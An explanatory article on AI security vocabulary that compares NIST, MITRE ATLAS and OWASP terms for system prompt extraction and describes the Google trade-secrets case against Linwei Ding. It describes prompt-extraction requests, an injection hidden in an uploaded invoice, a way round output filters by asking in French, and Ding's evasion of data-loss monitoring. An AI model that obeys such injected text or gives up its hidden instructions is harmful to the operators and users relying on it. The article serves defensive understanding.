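# What Leakage, Extraction, Exfiltration, Theft and Poisoning Mean in AI Security

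## What can be taken from an AI system, and the words for it

AI security is the branch of computer security that protects AI systems, and the information in and around them, from people who would copy, expose, alter or disable them. Its practitioners took most of their vocabulary from older fields. "Exfiltration" comes from computer security and "theft" from criminal law, while "leakage" has different technical meanings in computer security, cryptography and statistics. The words overlap, and writers often use two or three of them for a single event. The choice of word affects whether people look for a security flaw to fix, as they do when they hear that a model "leaked", or for a culprit, as they do when they hear of a theft.

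### A company chatbot and its assets

Suppose an insurer puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about policies and claims. The insurer pays an AI developer for access to its model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application.

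When a customer asks about a claim, the insurer's software assembles one long text. The text starts with the system prompt, the instructions the insurer wrote for the bot and keeps hidden. The software then adds the conversation so far, any relevant passages from a search of the insurer's files, and the new question. It sends the text to the developer's servers, where the model computes a reply from its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Many models first write out intermediate reasoning, which the customer sees only in summary or not at all. The answer comes back to the website, and either company may keep a log.

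Security people use the word "asset" for anything an attack might target. This modest chatbot has seven.

| Asset | Where it sits | Who can normally reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files on the developer's servers | A limited number of the developer's staff, and the machines that run the model |
| Training data | The developer's storage, with traces in the weights | The developer's staff; anyone, for the part that came from the public web |
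| System prompt | The insurer's code or settings; a copy travels with every message | The insurer's programmers and the developer's servers |
| Hidden reasoning | The developer's servers while the model works, and any logs | The developer; others see what the product shows them |
| Connected documents | The insurer's databases and file stores | The insurer's staff, according to their jobs, and the bot's search software |
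| User conversations | The insurer's logs, and often the developer's | The customer, and some staff at either company |
| Abilities | No file of their own; they arise from the weights and show in the answers | Anyone who can send the bot a message |

The abilities differ from the other items in the table because the developer's business depends on showing them to users. A competitor can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation, without access to any of the developer's files. If the developer had published its weights for anyone to download, as some do, it would make no sense to speak of stealing them, but the claims files and the system prompt would still need as much protection.

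### Properties, access and threat models

Security engineers sort harms to an asset by which of three properties they break. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, gives the usual definitions. Confidentiality means that authorised limits on who sees information are kept, and a customer who gets the bot to print a stranger's claim breaks it. Integrity means that information is guarded against improper change or destruction, and a fraudster who alters the repair-cost table the bot consults breaks it. Availability means that people can access and use information promptly and reliably, and a prankster who floods the bot with requests until nobody else can use it breaks it. Leakage, extraction and exfiltration are all failures of confidentiality, while poisoning is primarily a failure of integrity.

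Researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to say "privacy" where the rest of the security field says "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this usage and follow it, applying "privacy" both to attacks that extract a model's weights or architecture and to attacks that expose its training data. A copied weights file therefore counts in that literature as a privacy compromise, even if it reveals nothing about anyone. They add a fourth heading for generative systems, misuse enablement, which covers getting around the owner's restrictions on what a model will produce. Someone who persuades the insurer's bot to write a scam email has obtained no secret and changed no record, so the act doesn't fit well under any of the three older properties.

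What an attacker can do depends heavily on access. An engineer with a login to the developer's storage can copy the weights as a file. A customer has only query access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that query access varies between services. Some return only plain text, while others also return log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for the words it might have produced, and let the user adjust how the model picks among those words. More detailed replies give an attacker more information to use.

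Even if a developer uses cryptography to protect the training data and parameters throughout training, people who can only talk to the finished model may still be able to work out something about both. The model's answers depend on its parameters, which depend on the training data, so every answer carries a little information about them. This is probably the hardest point for anyone coming from ordinary computer security, where securing data properly keeps it safe.

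Some attackers can also write to places the system reads. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of training data, control of the model itself (for instance through a service that lets customers retrain it) and control of resources, meaning documents or web pages that the model takes in while running. A policyholder who uploads a repair invoice has a small amount of resource control. That can be enough for prompt injection, in which the model may follow a sentence buried in the invoice as an instruction, because it receives instructions and data in the same stream of text.

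A threat model is a statement of what needs protecting, from whom, what access that party has and what counts as success for them; a careful one also covers how much the attacker knows. Researchers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, "black-box" when the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal, and "gray-box" in between. For the insurer, one threat model might be to protect the system prompt from rival firms that have query access, and to count it as a failure if a rival recovers the rules in substance, even in different words. The definition of failure matters because a tester who counts only word-for-word copies could see a rival recover the rules in paraphrase and still report that the defence held.

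Another threat model for the same chatbot might concern the developer's own staff and the weights. NIST defines an insider as any person with authorised access to an organisation's resources, which includes many people who will never do anything wrong. The developer needs separate defences against the two threats, such as a limit on customers' questions to hinder the rival and locked drive ports to stop an insider from copying the weights to a removable drive.

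### What the words ordinarily mean

No single authority settles these terms. NIST's *Glossary* collects definitions online from the institute's many publications, but NIST warns against treating them as "official" or "preferred" and asks readers to cite the publication each one came from. The entry for *compromise*, for example, has nine definitions. Some cover only disclosure, others include modification, destruction or misuse, and one defines a verb meaning to reduce trust in a key or a device.

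"Leak" is among the broadest words in use. It means that information has ended up somewhere it should not be, whatever the cause. NIST defines information leakage as "the intentional or unintentional release of information to an untrusted environment". An insurer's programmer who pastes the system prompt into a public code repository by mistake has leaked it, and so has a colleague who posts it there out of spite. CPS-VO's *Data Leaks*, an explainer on a research community's website, likewise attributes leaks to both attacks and simple oversights, and treats exfiltration as one kind of leak.

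"Disclosure" is close in meaning to "leak", but one older source treats it more precisely than most later ones. Sirindhorn International Institute of Technology's *Threat Consequences* (2013) reproduces part of an internet security glossary from 2000 that separates consequences from the actions that cause them. Unauthorised disclosure is a consequence in which somebody gains access to data without authority to have it. Four kinds of action can lead to it. Exposure is the direct release of data, including through human error. Interception is catching data on its way between legitimate parties. Inference is gaining access indirectly, by reasoning from the characteristics or by-products of communications. Intrusion is getting round a system's protections. A writer who uses this scheme has to name the action as well as the consequence, whereas "the chatbot leaked" leaves out the action.

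In NIST's catalogue, "breach" applies only to personally identifiable information. It covers cases where an outsider may have seen the data, even if this is not confirmed, and cases where an authorised user looked at it for an unauthorised purpose. A claims handler who reads a former husband's file out of curiosity has therefore caused a breach. An engineer who steals a model's weights has caused one only if personal data went with them. NIST's *Privacy Breach* entry, from a different publication, adapts the same wording to "data" without limiting it to personal information. The storage-industry association SNIA takes its definition of a data breach from an international standard, which also includes the accidental destruction of protected data if a security failure led to it.

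"Exfiltration" is about movement, and NIST defines it as "the unauthorized transfer of information from a system", without mentioning motive. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue's *Exfiltration* page includes motive, describing an adversary who is "trying to steal data". An employee who breaks the rules by emailing claims files home to finish work over the weekend has exfiltrated them by NIST's definition, but it is doubtful that this counts as exfiltration by MITRE's.

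MITRE gives a more useful account of how attackers get data out. They typically gather the data first, then compress or encrypt it to make it less noticeable. They may send it over the channel they use to control the compromised machines, or over a separate one. They may also copy it to a USB drive, upload it to a cloud storage service or code repository that the company's firewall already allows, or transfer it to their own account with the company's cloud provider. Some send it in pieces small enough to avoid triggering an alarm, or at hours when heavy traffic looks normal.

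These assets differ greatly in size. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A system prompt of a thousand words takes up about six kilobytes, roughly thirty million times less, and fits in a single chat reply. Monitoring outgoing traffic for unusual volume is therefore a reasonable defence for the model but close to useless for the prompt.

"Theft" has several technical senses as well as its legal one. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) lists three: theft of data, which is acquiring and using it without authority; theft of service, which is using a system without authority; and theft of functionality, which is acquiring the actual hardware or software. The chatbot's claims files fit under data, and its weights fit fairly well under functionality. Its abilities fit badly, because a competitor who imitates the model from its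 answers gets much of the functionality but none of the actual software, and may have paid for every query.

### Copies, and words that answer different questions

Theft also had an older, more literal meaning in this field. The glossary of 2000, in Sirindhorn International Institute of Technology's excerpt, lists stealing a shipment of magnetic tapes or disks under interception. Copying a weights file, unlike taking a box of tapes, leaves the developer with the original. CPS-VO makes this part of its definition of exfiltration, which describes copying or transmitting data "without affecting the source data". NIST's *data loss* entry defines "loss" as exposure through theft or leakage, so a company can suffer data loss while still having all its data.

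When someone copies a model or a system prompt, the owner loses exclusive control of it, and words made for physical property describe that loss poorly. The owner may not notice, because nothing is missing. Getting the copy back settles little, since nobody can show that it was the only one. A copy can also be partial or approximate in ways that physical property cannot, such as two-thirds of a system prompt or a model that gives the same answer as the original nine times in ten. Trade-secret law fits these cases better than the ordinary idea of theft because it protects secrecy rather than possession.

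Much of the confusion goes away once the terms are understood to describe different aspects of an event, so that several can apply at once. Leakage is an outcome. Extraction is a method of recovering hidden information by querying a model and analysing its answers. Exfiltration is a movement of data, theft is a wrong, and poisoning is a change to an input. If a rival's analyst asks the insurer's bot two hundred careful questions and pieces together its system prompt, the analyst has extracted the prompt and the prompt has leaked. Whether this is theft depends on the law and on the terms the analyst agreed to. Whether it is exfiltration depends on the definition used, because some frameworks written for AI also apply the word to what people learn through queries. An engineer who copies the weights to a drive has exfiltrated them without extracting anything in this sense. If a hidden instruction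 in an invoice makes the bot send a customer's details to a stranger, poisoning has caused exfiltration, and a report that mentions only one of them is incomplete.

Each word also suggests its own remedy. Extraction suggests limiting queries and watching for suspicious ones, measures that Vassilev and colleagues recommend using with caution because determined, well-funded attackers can get round them. Exfiltration suggests controlling how data leaves the system, theft suggests contracts and legal action, and poisoning suggests checking where documents and data came from. General security terms can mislead here too. CISA's *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US cybersecurity agency, defines a system's attack surface as the ways an adversary can enter it and potentially cause damage, but the rival's analyst never entered the system. NIST's definition fits a chatbot better because it includes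 the points where an attacker can try to extract data, such as the reply box on the insurer's website.

A headline such as "Insurer's chatbot leaks customer data" is compatible with a log file left on a public server, a clever customer, a dishonest employee and a booby-trapped invoice. Five questions tell these apart, and they work equally well on a prosecution, a laboratory experiment or a corporate incident report:

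1. Which asset was it? "The model" could mean the weights, the system prompt or the abilities.
2. Who acted? It may have been an outsider, an insider, a piece of software or nobody in particular.
3. With what permission? An employee's login and a customer's account both permit some uses and forbid others.
4. By what route did the information travel, or the tampering get in? Copying a file, asking questions and planting text in a document call for different defences.
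5. How much did they obtain? The answer can run from a single sentence to a complete working copy, and for an experiment it depends on what the researchers chose to count as success.

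## How NIST, MITRE and OWASP name the taking of a system prompt

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's chatbot to repeat every sentence of the conversation so far. The system prompt is part of the text the model receives, so a complete answer includes it. If the bot complies, the customer sees the insurer's hidden instructions, including a rule that the bot may offer a goodwill payment of up to £200, but only to a customer who has complained twice.

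Such simple requests often succeed in extracting a system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small, fixed set of requests extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

In this case, a customer with ordinary query access asked a question and obtained the whole system prompt. NIST calls this prompt extraction in its taxonomy. MITRE has two separate entries for it in its catalogue of attacks on AI. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, called it system prompt leakage in 2025 and hidden context exposure in 2026. The names differ mostly because the three bodies sort attacks for different readers.

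### NIST sorts by what the attacker is after

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2e2025, classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The insurer's bot is a generative system because it writes text, whereas a spam filter that only labels messages is a predictive one. The customer acts at the deployment stage, after training has finished. The goal is to obtain restricted information, which NIST calls a privacy compromise. The capability is query access, and the customer's lack of inside knowledge makes the attack black-box.

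These answers lead to a short list of attacks that includes prompt extraction (NISTAML.035). Data extraction is listed nearby, and model extraction is in the matching list for predictive systems. Each name gives the asset first and the method second. The names don't indicate whether the attacker broke a law or a contract, or whether anyone was harmed.

NIST lists prompt injection under all four of the attacker goals it recognises for generative systems, because an attacker can use it to disrupt a service, distort its answers, obtain secrets or get round its restrictions. The customer's request could therefore count as both prompt injection, which describes the technique, and prompt extraction, which describes the aim.

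NIST's glossary defines prompt extraction as an attack that "tries to divulge" the system prompt or other normally hidden information in the model's context. This is broader than the name suggests, because trying to extract a stranger's claims file would also count if the software had placed the file in the context. Failed attempts count too, so under NIST's definition a company could correctly report ten thousand prompt extraction attacks in a month without having lost any prompts.

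The term also covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, since Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional hacking to older taxonomies. If an intruder broke into the insurer's servers and read the same prompt in a settings file, the insurer would lose the same text, but NIST's taxonomy would have no entry for the attack.

The glossary has no entries for exfiltration, leakage or theft, though the document uses such words freely. It discusses prompt extraction under the heading "Prompt and context stealing" and describes model extraction as a way to exfiltrate information about a model. The chapter on predictive systems describes a privacy compromise as an attack that causes "unintended leakage" of restricted information, while the chapter on generative systems describes it as one in which the attacker seeks unauthorised access. An attempt is enough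 under the second wording, but the first requires information to leak. The document doesn't specify whether exfiltration requires a file to move or whether stealing requires a legal wrong.

"Stealing" is used broadly here, and includes taking prompts that may never have been system prompts. One example is PromptStealer, a method that takes an AI-generated image and reconstructs the prompt somebody typed to produce it. A captioning model recovers the subject, and a classifier recovers the stylistic terms. The stated reason for grouping these cases is that prompts can embody expertise, so their owners may regard them as commercial secrets.

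Viewing the prompt as a valuable text leads to a defence that compares each outgoing reply with the prompt and blocks the reply if they match. Some versions look for a marker word planted in the prompt, and others look for shared runs of words. Vassilev and colleagues warn that nobody has rigorously proven these defences. One weakness is that a customer who asks for the instructions in French will get a reply that shares few words with the English original.

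### MITRE sorts by what the attacker is doing

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. Its 2026.07 release has sixteen tactics, each describing an adversary's immediate purpose. Each tactic includes techniques for achieving that purpose. MITRE also labels techniques by maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realized, so a security team can separate attacks that have happened from those that are only plausible.

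The catalogue suits people who reconstruct or rehearse a whole campaign. In such a campaign, an adversary might read the victim's published research, open an account, explore the system, gather what is useful, get it out and then do damage. Each technique is named as an instruction the adversary might follow, such as "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" or, for the insurer's case, "Extract LLM System Prompt" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model that runs a chatbot).

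ATLAS places Extract LLM System Prompt under the Exfiltration tactic, in which the adversary tries to steal "AI artifacts", such as models and datasets, or other information about the system. It also lists a technique for learning the system prompt under Discovery, in which the adversary is still working out what the environment contains. Exfiltration fits a rival insurer that wants the prompt itself so it can copy the goodwill rules, while Discovery fits a fraudster who wants to know which payment tools the bot can operate in order to prepare for something else. Both may type the same question and receive the same reply, so someone reading the chat log would have to guess the purpose or wait for the next message.

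MITRE's descriptions of Discovery and Exfiltration don't suit a chatbot very well. It describes Discovery partly as gathering information after a compromise, but the customer has compromised nothing. Its description of Exfiltration, as stealing data "from your network", closely follows the one in ATT&CK. That description suits an intruder with a large file to move, but the customer needed only the chatbot's reply to get the system prompt.

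ATLAS uses "exfiltration" for much more than copying files. It includes membership inference, an attack that estimates whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The adversary may gain only that estimated yes or no. Exfiltration in ATLAS therefore means something close to "obtaining information one was not supposed to have", and a reader who expects a copied database will misunderstand a report that uses ATLAS terms.

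ATLAS defines the Exfiltration tactic as stealing, and separately lists intellectual property theft as a harm that an attack can cause. This lets an analyst record what the rival insurer did separately from the harm to the victim. But an analyst who files the act under Exfiltration has already called it stealing, before a lawyer has looked at the terms of service. MITRE does not explain in its description of the tactic what makes a taking a theft, and "steal" here seems to mean "take, as an adversary".

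ATLAS covers routes that NIST leaves out. Its technique for extracting the prompt includes reading it from a configuration file. Another entry, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, covers an adversary who searches public code repositories and finds, among other things, a model's configuration. This would include the system prompt that an insurer's programmer pasted into a repository by mistake, but only once an adversary picks it up. The programmer's mistake has no entry, because every entry describes something an adversary does.

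### OWASP sorts by what the developer should fix

OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* is a ranked list for developers who build software on language models. Most of its headings are names of weaknesses, such as Excessive Agency (giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs) and Improper Output Handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it). The names don't need to mention an attacker, because the developer's task is the same whoever the attacker is.

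OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* defines the vulnerability as the risk that a system prompt contains sensitive information that nobody was meant to discover. This is an unusual sense of "leakage", because the insurer's application has the vulnerability as soon as its prompt contains a database password, even if no customer has asked the bot anything. OWASP tells developers that the prompt "should not be considered a secret", and sees no real risk in a customer printing all of it if it contains nothing sensitive.

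OWASP illustrates the point with a bank whose chatbot has a prompt stating a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a total loan limit of $10,000. An attacker who learns the limits may find a way past them, but only if the bank relies on the model to enforce them. The remedy is to enforce them in the bank's ordinary software, which will refuse a transaction over the limit whatever the chatbot says. Similarly, if the insurer's payment system checks that a customer has complained twice, nobody can collect £200 after one complaint, even if they have read the rule. However, anyone who reads the rule still has a reason to complain a second time. Access controls can't prevent this, and it may matter a lot to the insurer.

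In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues allow that a system prompt may be a commercial secret, while OWASP advises developers not to treat it as a secret at all. I think these positions are compatible despite the apparent disagreement, because a company can want to keep its prompt hidden for commercial reasons and still build nothing that fails when the prompt gets out. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a bot's rules by using it and watching how it responds, so a defence that only blocks the prompt's exact wording can still let those rules out.

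OWASP published the 2026 edition in August, drawing on hundreds of contributors and records of thousands of incidents (OWASP, 2026). The new edition renames System Prompt Leakage as Hidden Context Exposure, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide to the changes by the security vendor Invicti. The entry now covers everything the application gives the model without showing it to the user, including developers' instructions, retrieved policy documents and descriptions of the tools the model can use.

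*Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, the training company SecureFlag's version of the entry, describes hidden context that an attacker may extract, infer or reconstruct, so the definition now clearly covers a rival who pieces the rules together from the bot's behaviour. Exposure matters for security when it materially increases what an attacker can do. In one scenario, an attacker obtains only the names and parameters of the bot's tools. No password gets out and nobody has broken a rule yet, but the attacker has learned what to target next. Severity runs from informational, for a prompt with nothing important in it, to critical, for one with working credentials.

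The new name brings OWASP's term closer in meaning to NIST's "prompt extraction", whose definition already included other hidden information in the context. But the names now differ more, because both contained the word "prompt" in 2025 and OWASP's no longer does.

The names of the categories also affect OWASP's ranking. Invicti reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and that the incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote of practitioners for the rest. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but the incident data alone would have put it outside the top ten. OWASP attributes this to companies defending hard against injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach the databases. Part of the gap may also come from how incidents are classified. If a customer uses an injection to obtain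 a system prompt, the incident fits two categories, one for the method and one for the result, and the totals depend on which one the person classifying it chooses.

### What became of "model theft"

The first OWASP list, from 2023, had a heading called Model Theft. It covered intruders who copied a model's files and outsiders who queried a model until they could build an imitation. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added system prompt leakage.

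OWASP kept the imitation part under another heading, Unbounded Consumption. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the current version as a failure to control how much people use a model, which attackers can exploit to disrupt the service, run up the owner's bills or "steal intellectual property through model cloning". These outcomes have little in common for the victim, but OWASP groups them because a limit on queries helps against each. That grouping is sensible for a developer deciding what to build.

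It works less well for the other half of the old entry. An employee who copies a weights file to a drive makes no queries, so a query limit won't stop them. The insurer can ignore this problem because it rents its model and has no weights to lose. The company that trained the model can't, and will have to look elsewhere for guidance. A reader who finds no heading with "theft" in the 2025 list could easily but wrongly conclude that OWASP had stopped worrying about it.

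### Terms in law and international standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses its own terms. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, "confidentiality attacks" and model flaws.

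The Act briefly explains its poisoning and evasion terms. It describes data poisoning, for example, as an attack that tries to manipulate the training data set. It does not explain "confidentiality attacks". Prompt extraction presumably qualifies, but so would almost anything else that NIST classes as a privacy attack, since the Act uses the older security term where NIST uses "privacy". The article's opening requirement is also about altering a system, which a customer does not do by reading a prompt. The insurer's bot is probably outside the article's scope anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, which is different from answering questions about claims.

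ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard giving guidance on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. Companies often write ISO standards into their contracts, so its terminology could spread further than that of a research taxonomy.

### The same events in three vocabularies

The differences in naming go beyond system prompts. In the table, the OWASP column gives the nearest heading in the 2026 list, and the ATLAS column gives the tactic where it is more informative than the technique.

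| Event | NIST taxonomy | ATLAS | OWASP list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets a chatbot to print its system prompt | Prompt extraction, a privacy compromise | Extract LLM System Prompt, under Exfiltration; or a Discovery technique | Hidden Context Exposure |
| An intruder reads the prompt in a settings file | Outside the taxonomy | Extract LLM System Prompt | Hidden Context Exposure, if the contents help an attacker |
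| An outsider imitates a model by querying it | Model extraction, a privacy compromise | Exfiltration, with intellectual property theft as a possible harm | Unbounded Consumption |
| An outsider works out whether a record was in the training data | Membership inference, a privacy compromise | Exfiltration | No heading of its own; Sensitive Information Disclosure is nearest |
| An engineer copies the weights to a drive | Outside the taxonomy | Exfiltration | No heading of its own |
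| Someone tampers with training data | Data poisoning, under several goals | A way to stage an attack or keep a foothold | Data and Model Poisoning |

The bodies agree most on the word in the poisoning row, although they differ over how much it covers. Most of their disagreements are over the terms for taking information.

### One shared vocabulary or several

Vassilev and colleagues make part of the case for a single vocabulary when they point to notable differences in terminology between communities and offer their taxonomy as a step towards bridging them. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, argue that studying each kind of attack separately hides how the attacks affect one another. Poisoning a model's training data can make membership inference easier, and a successful model extraction can help an attacker recover training data. But planting a backdoor,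 a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, can make a later model extraction less effective. A company whose poisoning and privacy teams use unrelated lists may miss these connections.

Wang and Luan's proposed scheme sorts attacks by the direction of influence between data and models. Poisoning runs from data to model, training data extraction from model to data, model extraction from model to model, and watermark removal from data to data. Taking a system prompt has no obvious place in this scheme. The prompt comes out through the model, which suggests model to data, but Wang and Luan define that class by what an attacker learns about training data, and the insurer's prompt was never training data. Any unified scheme has to choose what to sort by, and some events will fit its categories badly.

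Having several vocabularies makes it harder to count cases. Ogbanufe and Agrawal compared 52 case studies from ATLAS with the OWASP list and found "substantial but uneven alignment". Some OWASP categories rarely appear in ATLAS, and some vulnerabilities are specific to one kind of input or output. OWASP's categories also omit the preparations that adversaries make before an attack. I don't think that last omission is a fault, because a developer can't patch an adversary's reading of the insurer's technical blog, though an investigator should record it.

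OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) translates between frameworks by linking 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act and publications from NIST and ISO. This lets each organization keep the categories that suit its readers. But someone has to maintain every link, and a name change like the one OWASP made in 2026 can break comparisons between years. According to Invicti, the appendix to the 2026 list maps its risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS and two other NIST publications, but omits AI 100-2. A developer who starts at Hidden Context Exposure can therefore follow the appendix to ATLAS without coming across the term "prompt extraction".

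Translating between the lists still seems better than merging them, because investigators, researchers and developers need different lists. They don't need different meanings for ordinary verbs, though, so NIST, MITRE and OWASP could keep all their categories and still agree on whether exfiltration includes what a person learns by asking questions, whether storing a secret badly is enough to count as a leak, and whether "steal" implies a legal wrong. The crosswalk doesn't settle these questions by matching risks to controls.

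## Theft: the Google trade-secrets case and the laws on model weights

Security catalogues leave open whether "steal" implies a legal wrong, but a criminal court has to settle that question. American law defines the theft of a trade secret, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco applied that definition to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Ding had joined the company in 2019 to write software that helped the chips in its data centres run efficiently. His job allowed him to read confidential documents about those data centres, and over about a year he copied more than a thousand of these documents to his own account.

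### What Ding copied, and how

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how Ding copied the contents of internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. The uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Google had a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers in and out of its network, but copying the material into Notes first helped him evade immediate detection. Prosecutors called this exfiltration, which fits even the narrowest definition of the word because the data left Google's system for an account that Ding controlled.

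Google logged its employees' file transfers, but it didn't find these uploads until the end of December 2023. Earlier that month it had noticed a separate upload that Ding had made in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted every copy. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. Google then learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of Zhisuan, a Chinese startup he had founded, and searched his network history.

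Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. They argued at trial that 105 of those documents contained trade secrets, which they sorted into seven categories. All seven consist of designs and specifications for Google's own machine-learning chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs), the machines it builds around other companies' graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

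None of the seven categories includes weights. The indictment doesn't list the other files, so we can't rule out weights completely, but the way Ding copied the files makes them very unlikely. A model with 100 billion parameters, printed at 500 numbers to a page, would fill 200 million pages. Ding took designs for the systems that train and run models, but someone who reads that he stole "AI technology" could easily think he took the models themselves.

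### The elements of the crime

Section 1839 of Title 18 of the US Code defines a trade secret. Section 1832 makes it a crime to steal one for somebody's economic benefit, and section 1831 covers stealing one to benefit a foreign government, which is called economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's original *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of theft. A year later, prosecutors replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret.

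Section 1839 requires the owner of a trade secret to have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Prosecutors pointed to Google's guards, badge readers, two-factor logins, confidentiality agreements and staff training, and said that only employees who needed the secrets for their work could open them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers disputed this, telling the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents and that some had no confidentiality notice. The lawyers had also mentioned a document marked "Confidential" that was a picture of a cartoon. These facts are awkward for Google, but the legal standard is reasonable care, and the law would never protect anyone if every successful copying proved that the precautions had been inadequate.

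The information must have **economic value** because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. At the start of the trial, the defence compared each document to one piece of a puzzle, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). It argued that the value lay in the billions of dollars Google had spent building the system, and that much of the technology was in published patents. Prosecutors replied through expert witnesses that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", on which Google had spent more than ten years.

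The puzzle argument would be much weaker in a case about weights, because someone with a leading model's weights file and enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

Section 1832 covers copying, downloading, uploading or sending a trade secret without authorisation, as well as carrying it away, so it did not matter that Google still had its originals. Ding's permission to read the documents did not help him either, because his employment agreement allowed him to use them only for Google's benefit.

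Section 1839 separately defines "improper means" to include bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, and to exclude reverse engineering and independent derivation. The definition applies mainly in civil suits for misappropriation rather than in prosecutions like this one. It matters to anyone who learns about a model by querying it, and therefore to the dispute over whether distillation is theft.

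The court also had to decide when the theft happened. In December 2023 Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer, and prosecutors argued that this was a second instance of the same crime. Judge Vince Chhabria doubted this at a hearing in May 2026, saying he could not see how moving "the stuff he already stole to a different medium" was another theft. On that reading, the theft was complete when each file reached Ding's account, before anyone else had seen it. Ding could therefore be guilty even if, as the defence said in closing, he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them".

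To convict Ding of theft, prosecutors had to prove that he meant the secrets to benefit someone other than Google economically, and that he knew or intended that this would injure Google. An engineer who took the same files home to finish a report would have broken company rules but not committed this crime. The defence told jurors that they were not there to decide whether Ding was a bad employee.

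### The verdict and the sentence

The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts, Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology* that he had stolen thousands of pages "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

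The jurors had to mark which documents they considered stolen trade secrets. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026) reports the defence's claim that they did not find 97 of 112 alleged secrets proven, which would leave fifteen. The amount Ding stole could therefore be given as 1,255 documents if it means what he copied, 105 if it means what prosecutors called secret, or about fifteen if it means what the jury accepted.

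Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He was more skeptical of the espionage counts. He had ruled earlier, as Courthouse News reported, that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. But the defendant must still intend or know that the theft will benefit such a government, or an agent or instrumentality of one. The uploads ended in spring 2023, while most of the evidence of Ding's interest in Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors argued that he had planned to work with such bodies from the start. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer the earlier intention from the later conduct, according to Courthouse News' *Judge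 skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

In August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that by late 2023 the evidence showed merely "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft and espionage charges involved the same files, taken by the same person by the same route. They differed only in Ding's state of mind when he uploaded the files, which network logs don't record.

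The theft counts alone carried up to ten years each. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The judge had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing.

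In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the Beijing startup programme that had backed Zhisuan. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the department used a 2023 law against foreigners who engage in or benefit from "significant theft" of American trade secrets. The law applies whether or not a foreign state was behind the theft, so the acquittal on espionage did not prevent the sanctions.

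### Why people called LLaMA a leak

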